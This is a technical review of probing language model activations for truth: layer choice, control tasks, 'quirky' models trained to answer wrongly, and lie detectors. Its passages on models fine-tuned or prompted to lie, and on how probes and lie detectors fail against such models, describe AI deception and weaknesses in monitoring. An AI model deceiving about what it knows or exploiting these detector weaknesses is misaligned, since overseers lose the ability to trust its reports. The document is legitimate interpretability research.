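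For each model, one would train a linear probe and an MLP of width 256 on the peak layer and on the last layer, with 100,000 labels and again with a million. One would use last-layer vectors from both before and after the final normalisation. If the MLP closed most of the accuracy gap between the two layers, the last layer would still contain truth information that a linear probe misses. A simple rotation of the truth direction couldn't explain the gap, since a retrained linear probe adapts to it.

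Even then, the MLP might be computing the truth value itself instead of reading one that the model had stored. It could do this by comparing two things the model had left in the vector, such as the city's actual country and the country in the sentence, as the multiplying network does in the invented example. To check, one could train a separate probe for each of the two and see whether both remain readable at the last layer.

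If both probes stayed about 0.08 behind even with a million labels, that part of the truth information would be out of reach for probes of that size, which is much the same as lost for anyone monitoring a model. This would not strictly prove the information was lost, because the last vector can in principle determine the whole prompt, so a large enough probe could recover the text and classify the statement from it.

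## Does a mid-layer probe read what the model knows?

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, rests on this argument: a probe on a middle layer can separate true statements from false ones, so the model must represent truth there. If it represents truth, it knows which statements are true. If probes do worse at the last layer, or the probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the model must know more than it reveals.

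### Signals that go along with truth

In a set of labelled statements, the true ones usually differ from the false ones in other ways too. They may be more familiar, for example, or more widely believed. A probe only has to reproduce the labels, so it can use any of these properties. The early-layer probes that ignored the word "not" used one such property, whether a city and a country belonged together.

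Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two ways of reading beliefs from LLaMA 30B's activations. One was Azaria and Mitchell's trained probe, and the other was contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs almost no truth labels. CCS looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, and a second condition stops it from answering 0.5 to everything. They found that both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also argue that, for conceptual reasons, the methods would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs.

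Truth satisfies the two CCS conditions, but so do the opinions of a confident conspiracy theorist who accepts a statement and rejects its negation. The conditions therefore can't distinguish the truth from what he believes. Labels can't distinguish them either if the probe is trained only on statements where his opinions match the truth, as they probably do about which country Paris is in.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried eight existing probes on characters of this sort. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing personas whose beliefs contradict reality, so the probes had to judge answer correctness. Many of them failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe can score well just by recognising the persona. The researchers call for training data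 in which truth varies independently of the properties that normally accompany it.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this using part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always have tag 17. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

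Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, an older language model with two main layers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Small nonlinear network | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small nonlinear network | Second | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

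Accuracy is slightly higher on the first layer, but selectivity is higher on the second by a wider margin. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on the first layer relies more on word identity because it is easier to read there.

Truth probes could also score well by memorising names, but this probably doesn't create the middle-layer peak. Rizwan and colleagues found that a token's identity is hardest to read around the middle of current models. If that also holds for the names in a statement, memorising them would help probes in early and late layers more than those in the middle, and correcting for it would make the peak stand out more. Memorisation would also help little on Wu and Wei's data, which uses paired statements and tests probes on unfamiliar relations.

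*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too different from the real one. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which has little to do with language.

A more serious limitation is that a truth probe could look highly selective while only detecting how familiar a statement sounds. Such a probe would do well on truth and no better than guessing on random labels for new statements. A useful control has to target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control. Its probes predict whether a vector taken from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Vectors from early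 in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position and trained a second set of probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

The equivalent for truth would be to shuffle the labels among statements of similar familiarity. Servedio and colleagues did something similar with their plausible falsehoods, which lowered accuracy on OPT-6.7B but did not move the peak. Predictability therefore probably explains only part of the original score.

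### Models trained to answer wrongly

The best evidence that middle-layer probes track truth comes from models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob.

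| Dataset | What the model judges | Bob's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Whether a city is the capital of its region | Says yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Hemisphere | Whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere | Says yes if its longitude is above zero |
| Science questions | Whether a proposed answer is right | Says yes if the answer appears in an accompanying passage |
| Addition | Whether a sum is right | Accepts the true result with its first digit raised by one |

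The other eight datasets cover city populations, book authors, the sentiment of reviews, whether one sentence implies another, and four more kinds of arithmetic.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's own answer are the same, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe will detect. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, a probe that has learned to predict the model's answer will reproduce Bob's mistakes.

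They measured how much of the gap between Bob and Alice each probe recovered:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on right answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.89. The floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's answers in his prompts, which averaged 0.53. The best method, a logistic probe that used the model's vectors for both possible answers at once, recovered 89 per cent of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85. An ordinary logistic probe on the last token of the prompt recovered 81 per cent.

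In a harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still recovered 75 per cent and reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a ceiling of 0.87. This answers part of the worry about correlates, because whatever these probes detect in the middle layers still tracks the right answer when the model's output no longer does.

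The later layers were less reliable, because probes there sometimes followed Bob's answers instead. But the last layer still contained information about the right answers. A logistic probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on the right answers in Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 there on hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. Probes from the middle layers transferred better between contexts, which is a different advantage from the higher accuracy those layers show in a layer profile. A profile trains and tests each probe on the same kind of data, so it can't show whether the probe will keep tracking truth when the model starts to answer wrongly.

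The setting also favours probes. Fine-tuning trained the models to give the right answers to these questions under Alice's name, and it mostly changed the weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the average share of the gap recovered in the harder test fell from 56 to 53 per cent, so limiting the weight changes made little difference. They doubt that a model could keep every persona's knowledge readable in all contexts.

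Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that most existing models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. He trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When he prompted ordinary models to lie, four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the performance of every detector that used activations or token probabilities dropped sharply. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

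### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe may detect a truth signal that doesn't affect the model's answers. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark flipped many TRUE/FALSE answers by shifting activations along a truth direction, which is evidence that the signal affects answers, at least in the two larger LLaMA-2 models.

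In a sparse-autoencoder study, Tiwari and colleagues found little overlap between the features a truth probe weights most and those that most affect the model's answer. They also tested the features directly by telling Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, removing features at layer 20, and counting how often its answer changed between "True" and "False".

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
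|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features important to both the probe and the answer | 12.1% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The truth direction affects the model's answers, but the features that best match the probe account for only about a third of that effect. Those features also shifted the probe's score about three times as much as the shared features did. So a researcher who picked the features with the most weight in a probe would mostly find what the probe responds to and miss much of what the model uses.

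Even removing the whole direction left about 82 per cent of answers unchanged. The model may hold the same information along other directions, later layers may rebuild it, or the answers may have depended little on truth to begin with. In a run on 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 of them before any removal. Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and 4 answers the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistent shift as a sign that the features are causal. They are causal in the sense that removing them makes "False" more likely, but features that pushed every statement a little towards "True" would give the same result, whether or not they tracked which statements were true. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

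Mallen and colleagues ran a related test on the quirky models by reflecting activations to the opposite side of a probe's boundary. Mass-mean directions changed the output much more than logistic regression directions did. But the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where mass-mean probes transferred best from Alice to Bob. They suggest that the altered vectors may have disrupted the later layers, so the small effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

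Marín looked for a single layer responsible for the difference between right and wrong answers. For each question, he took the run with the wrong answer attached and replaced the input to one layer with the matching input from the run with the right answer. He then measured how far the score of the right answer recovered:

e = (patched score − wrong-run score) / (right-run score − wrong-run score).

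In LLaMA-2 13B the average effect was about zero at every depth. In Mistral 7B it was 0.32 on questions where a surface cue misleads, but the standard deviation was 0.96 and the effect didn't persist across neighbouring layers. StableLM-2 1.6B recovered fully at every layer, including the first, which Marín attributed to a software fault, so he excluded the model. He says that the processing could be spread over many layers or happen in one place that this method misses, and that two models of similar design are a narrow basis for any conclusion.

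His zero effect is hard to reconcile with the experiment as he describes it. The two runs differ only in their last token, and earlier tokens can't attend to it, so the vectors for the question are identical in both. Replacing the whole vector at the answer token should therefore make the rest of the computation identical to the right-answer run, giving e = 1 at every layer. At the first layer, the replacement amounts to swapping the wrong answer for the right one. The StableLM profile that he excluded is close to this prediction, although some of its values were above 1, which does point to a fault. The near-zero effect in the other two models suggests that the replacement missed the answer token. His puzzling starting cosine of 1.00 raises the same doubt about the position he read. Until someone checks this, the result isn't evidence for or against the model's use of a truth signal.

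### When probes beat the model's own answers

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes with that of the model's own answers on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The probes were more accurate in every case. On GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5 per cent against 61.8 for the model's answers on BoolQ, 88.6 against 84.1 on SciQ, and 71.0 against 50.4 on CREAK.

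They then measured how confident each method was when the two disagreed. If the model knew the right answer but said something else, the probe should often be confidently right while the model is confidently wrong. This happened in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the model's answers were no better than guessing and where they think a better prompt would probably change the results. On the other datasets, at least one of the two was usually unsure.

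Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. When a well-calibrated method gives an answer 60 per cent probability, it is right about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-J's answers were poorly calibrated on two of the three datasets, while the probes were well calibrated on all three. A probe can do slightly better on uncertain questions by judging the odds more accurately, without access to an answer that the model holds back.

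Probes also have the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe was still ahead only on BoolQ, by 1.7 points. Their probes used the last layer, and they found no substantial differences at other layers. So in the two older models they studied, the middle layers don't seem to have held much information that the last layer lacked.

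A different question can also bring out information missing from a model's first answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies they had been fine-tuned to tell, achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. If a model can output the information when asked, a wrong first answer doesn't show that the information exists only in the activations.

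Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain how a probe can be right where the model is wrong even though the model's output scores still contain the information. Suppose there are two possible answers, each correct half the time. The model always gives the first a score of 0. It gives the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always picks the higher-scoring first answer, so it is wrong half the time, but its score for the second answer always identifies the correct one.

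They tested this on Pythia-1.4B with a memory task unrelated to statement truth. Each text paired names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked for one name's task. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, they compared a decoder that read the last vector with one that read only the output scores. The first was right 14.0 per cent of the time and the second 18.1 per cent, and the difference in their average loss was within the noise. The test therefore gave no sign that the last vector held anything the output scores lacked, although each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer.

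During Pythia-1.4B's training, the gap between the best-layer and last-layer probes grew to 0.317. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this gap neither shows that information disappears at the last layer nor explains the model's errors.

### What would justify the word "knows"

Mallen and colleagues list properties that a representation of truth should have, without offering a philosophical definition of truth. It should agree with human judgement where people are confident, stay the same under paraphrase and changes of personal preference, be internally consistent, and be useful, either for the model's own predictions or for other tasks. These properties make a reasonable test for "knows" if we require that the model itself uses the representation.

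Middle-layer probes pass the first part easily, but the results on consistency are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain city sentences also handle negated ones by the middle layers, and the quirky models' probes mostly still work when Alice is replaced by Bob. The persona tests and Cooney's trained models show that probes can still fail when the model's behaviour doesn't match the truth. There is less evidence on use. Pushing activations along a truth direction can change answers, but researchers have rarely checked whether the model relies on that direction to answer correctly.

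The layer profile addresses only the first part. It shows the depth at which a newly trained probe best separates true from false statements in one dataset. It involves no change of context, no intervention, and no measurement of the model's answers. The late decline is a difference in accuracy between probes at different layers, so it can't show that the model knows more than it says.

A convincing case that a mid-layer probe reads what the model knows would need further experiments, all on the same model. A probe trained at the peak layer on ordinary statements would have to keep separating true from false when statements were negated or the model was prompted to adopt a persona. It would also have to make confident, correct predictions on questions that the model still got wrong after researchers had tried several prompts and fine-tuned it to answer. Removing the probe's direction from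 the model's activations would have to reduce the model's accuracy towards chance while leaving its other abilities intact. No one seems to have done all of this on one model.

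## How to choose which layer to read

A poor choice of layer can spoil a test of what a probe detects. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared seven rules for choosing a layer. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had correctly answered questions from five sets. Average AUROC ranged from 0.60 with the worst rule to 0.73 with the best.

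### A labelled sweep

The most direct method is to train a probe at every layer on one set of labelled texts, choose the layer whose probe scores best on a second set, and report that probe's score on a third. The third set is needed because choosing the best score on the second set favours layers that did well there partly by chance.

A sweep takes little computing, because a single pass through the model produces the vectors for every layer. For 10,000 texts and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token vectors take up about 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Wang and colleagues trained the 32 probes on 9,000 examples and compared them on another 1,000 in about 30 seconds. Collecting the labels takes more work, but a trained probe needs most of them even without a sweep.

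Even 1,000 examples are too few to separate layers that score nearly the same. If half the answers are correct and AUROC is near 0.7, the standard error is about 0.016. The errors partly cancel when comparing neighbouring layers, since both process the same texts, but small differences can still reverse on new data. This matters for locating the peak, but hardly matters for someone who only wants a working probe, because either layer will do.

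A sweep also finds the best layer only for the kind of text in its validation set. If those texts share a template with the training set, the best layer may score highest because of that template.

### The variance ratio

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used a criterion that needs labels but no trained probes. It is the ratio of between-group to within-group variation that Poulis and colleagues also calculated, in symbols

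R = (‖m_true − m‖² + ‖m_false − m‖²) / (V_true + V_false),

where m_true and m_false are the average vectors of the two groups and m is the overall average. V_true and V_false are the variances within the groups, and both the squared distances and the variances are averages over all the vector's entries. The layer with the highest R wins.

Bürger and colleagues found the largest separation at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B across several datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also arrived at layer 12, counting from zero, for Llama-3.1-8B.

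The ratio can favour the wrong layer because it includes variation that a probe would ignore. In this invented example, each vector has two entries, and only the first depends on truth.

| | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: average for true and false statements | 1 and −1 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Entry 1: variance within each group | 1 | 1 |
| Entry 2: average for true and false statements | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
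| Entry 2: variance within each group | 9 | 49 |
| Variance ratio R | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 84.1% | 93.3% |

At layer 12, the top of the fraction is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the bottom is 5 + 5 = 10, so the ratio is 0.1. At layer 20, the top is 2.25 and the bottom is 50, so the ratio is 0.045. The ratio falls because the second entry has become much noisier, even though the probe improves. The result also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Bürger and colleagues describe their ratio as averaged over all dimensions, which may mean they divided entry by entry and then averaged. In the example, averaging that way raises the ratio from 0.1 to 1.125 and favours layer 20.

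A flat ratio is weak evidence that a model lacks a truth signal. In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues found a peak only for Spanish vocabulary and very little separation on other topics. They suggest that this model represents truth separately for each domain. Yet Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear probes did well on the same model, even on topics the probes weren't trained on. The ratio probably missed a signal that a trained probe could find.

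A strong polarity direction can also raise the ratio when it is calculated only on plain statements, because the true and false averages then differ by twice the sum of the general truth direction and the polarity direction. In an equal mixture of plain and negated statements, the polarity direction cancels out of the averages and adds to the variance within each group instead. Calculating the ratio on such a mixture is an easy precaution. In Llama-3.1-8B, that ratio would probably be highest at a layer somewhat after 12, where the general direction becomes the stronger of the two. Layer 12 still worked well for Bürger and colleagues, who fitted the general direction on both kinds of statement and separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98.

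### A layer tuned on simple facts

Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. The numerator can't grow until the model has computed whether the statement is true, which happens in later layers for sums than for simple facts. The denominator depends on everything else that varies between statements. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, one direction perpendicular to the truth direction accounts for 33 per cent of the variance for one-step sums, while the truth direction accounts for 1 per cent. For plain sentences about cities, the figures are 29 and 17 per cent.

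In this model, layer 25 is a better choice than layer 12 for a probe that has to cover both city sentences and one-step sums. Probes at layer 25 do well on both, and one trained only on one-step sums averages 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. A researcher who tuned the layer on city sentences could reasonably choose layer 12, but a probe at that layer does poorly on one-step sums, even when trained on them.

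Choosing a better layer doesn't always fix poor generalization, because the training data can limit a probe at least as much as the layer does. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city comparison scores 0.57 on counts over five cities, while a probe trained on those counts reaches 0.82. Similarly, a probe trained on two-step sums scores below 0.65 on three-step sums.

### Activation patching

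The methods so far are used to find the layer where truth is easiest to read, while activation patching tests which layers affect the model's output. In the Chicago and Toronto experiment, Marks and Tegmark replaced one vector at a time in the run on the false statement with its counterpart from the run on the true one. They scored each replacement by log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.

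A large rise towards TRUE means the replaced vector carried information the verdict depends on. Marks and Tegmark used the deepest layer at which replacing the vector at the statement's full stop still had this effect, which was layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. In deeper layers, later tokens have presumably already collected the relevant information from the full stop. A probe can still find a truth signal there, but the model may no longer use it at that token.

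Patching needs very few labelled statements but many runs. With a 40-token prompt and a 40-layer model, patching every token at every layer takes 1,600 runs for each pair of statements, though each run can start from the patched layer. The model must also be able to judge the statements correctly, or there is no effect to measure.

A replaced vector carries over everything that differs between the two prompts, including which city the statement named. A strong effect therefore shows that the vector affects the output, but not that the effect comes from the information about truth. The method can also fail to identify a layer, as it did at the full stop of statements about Spanish vocabulary in LLaMA-2-70B. Marín's near-zero effects may come from replacing the wrong token, so it is useful to check that swapping the answer at the first layer changes the output as expected.

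Marks and Tegmark report that their visualizations of true and false statements looked similar across a wide range of middle layers, so the exact choice of layer mattered little for simple facts. It mattered more once they added negation. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction when the statements are plain and along the opposite direction when they are negated. The two directions are at right angles by layer 12 and line up only in later layers. Someone who looked only at layer 12 could conclude that the model has two unrelated truth directions.

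### Rules that use no labels

Some rules choose a layer from the geometry of its vectors, without using true/false labels. Wang and colleagues use intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points without losing much information. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it takes up three-dimensional space.

They estimate the dimension by dividing the distance from each vector to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. Ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension. In a cloud of dimension d, half the ratios lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty.

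Intrinsic dimension usually peaks in a model's middle layers and often reaches a higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the late one reflects surface details that return as the model prepares its next token. This fits with Rizwan and colleagues' finding that token identity partly recovers in later layers.

The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID) rule scans from the first layer and stops at the earliest peak in intrinsic dimension. It skips a peak if the dimension dips afterwards and then rises at every layer until, w layers later, it is higher than the peak. The rule uses w = 7 for most models and w = 3 for the smallest, and other values gave similar results.

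The table gives the average AUROC across the five question sets when the probe reads the answer's last token. The labelled sweep selects the layer with the lowest validation loss.

| Model | Labelled sweep | First effective peak | Highest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.684 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.737 |
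| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.648 |

The rule does about as well as the sweep. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension does clearly worse, because on several datasets that layer is close to the output. On two summarization datasets, the rule did better than the sweep by 0.017 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 0.060 with Mistral. A method that uses labels can do worse than one that doesn't if its validation set is small or if low validation loss doesn't correspond to high AUROC. Loss and AUROC can disagree because loss also penalises badly calibrated probabilities.

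The rule saves little time, taking about 10 seconds instead of 30, and the probe still needs labels. It could help more when labels are scarce and a sweep would be noisy, but Wang and colleagues always trained on thousands of examples, so they didn't test that case. They measured answer correctness, so whether the rule works for statement truth is an open question.

Moving the probe to a different token helped far more than the choice between these rules. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or going off topic. When Wang and colleagues probed the end of the first sentence instead of the last token, average AUROC under their rule rose from 0.725 to 0.875. With Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence, it rose only from 0.853 to 0.869.

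Batra and colleagues propose another unlabelled rule, the Stable Geometry Index. It gives each layer a score with four parts:

- how far the strengths of variation along different directions depart from a simple power law;
- how many directions the vectors spread over;
- how stable that spread is, which includes intrinsic dimension;
- a mild preference for layers about 80 per cent of the way through the model.

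Across 383 combinations of encoder model and task, the layer chosen with the index beat the last layer by 1.20 percentage points on average. The best possible choice would have gained 3.00 points, so the index achieved 40 per cent of the possible gain.

On decoder-only models, the kind that truth-probe studies use, the index gained only 0.11 points of a possible 1.60, and none of the tasks involved judging truth. The index's preference for layers at 80 per cent of depth could also mislead on truth probes like Marín's, which peaked between 21 and 52 per cent. That preference contributes to the index's gain on encoders, which fell from 1.20 to 0.73 points without it.

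Rules that choose a layer without labels use only the activation vectors, so they choose the same layer whatever the probe is meant to detect. Better geometric measures would not change this. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, probes on Qwen3-1.7B did best in the middle layers for answer correctness and at the last layer for refusals. For a given set of questions, an unlabelled rule would choose the same layer for both tasks, so it could choose the best layer for at most one of them.

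### Reading several layers at once

Reading several layers may remove the need to choose one, but the probe then has more weights to fit, which can lower its accuracy. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe did worse than a single layer when labels were few. Even a small number of extra weights can hurt. Batra and colleagues compared the last layer with a learned weighted average of all layers on 191 of their encoder combinations. The average scored 0.83 points lower than the last layer, although the best single layer scored 2.38 points higher than the last layer.

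Another option is to read a band of layers, but the band still has to be in the right place. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that reads sparse-autoencoder features from such a band. With 100 features in every case, randomly selected layers did worse than the band its criterion picked, with an AUROC of 0.83 on familiar data and 0.76 on unfamiliar data.

A simpler option is to train separate probes on a few neighbouring layers and average their scores, which avoids fitting weights jointly across layers. The gain in accuracy is probably small. Suppose five probes each separate the mean scores of true and false statements by 3 standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging then raises accuracy from 93.3 to about 94.1 per cent. The larger benefit is protection against picking a single layer that looked best only by luck.

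### A fixed fraction of depth

The best layer varies too much between models for a fixed depth, such as 60 per cent, to suit them all. In the sweeps by Marín and by Wu and Wei, accuracy peaks anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths of the way through the model, and even models of similar size differ widely. A fraction from one study carries over only when the model family, task, token and label are all similar.

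How much accuracy is lost by reading the wrong layer depends on how sharply accuracy varies with depth. Answer-correctness probes on Qwen3-1.7B did about equally well over the last two thirds of the layers, so almost any layer in that range would do. In Armstrong and colleagues' test of Qwen-2.5-7B, reading at 0.60 of depth instead of 0.70 lowered accuracy by about 20 points. One can't know in advance which case applies. A fraction of depth is useful for deciding where to start looking, and someone who can train only a few probes could spread them between about 0.2 and 0.8 of depth, then try layers near the best one.

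### Practical rules

Results should include probe accuracy at every layer, because the best layer alone doesn't show whether the curve was flat or sharply peaked. They should also state the number of layers, which token was probed, the size of the test set, and whether the last vector was taken before or after the final normalisation, since each of these can change how the curve looks.

**The data used to choose the layer should differ from the test data.** Splitting one template at random into validation and test sets keeps a lucky choice of layer from inflating test accuracy, but both sets still share any shortcut in the template. Holding out whole topics or kinds of statement is a stricter check. If the probe will be used for a known task, such as checking sums, the selection data should include examples of that task from a different source than the test set.

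It helps to test probes on negated statements when choosing a layer, because an early-layer probe can be almost perfect on plain statements and still score false negated statements above true ones. Negation also helps to separate truth from likelihood. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. For plain statements about cities and Spanish words it was 0.85 and 0.95, and for the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89. A probe that only detected likely text would therefore do well on the plain statements and fail badly on the negated ones. Training on both kinds is better still, and it improved accuracy on other datasets in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

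**A weak last-layer probe does not show that a model lacks information about a statement's truth.** A probe on the same model may do well ten layers earlier, at another token or with more labels. Before concluding that the information is missing, a researcher should try those options and also ask the model directly, since a model can sometimes judge a statement correctly when a linear probe on its last layer does poorly.
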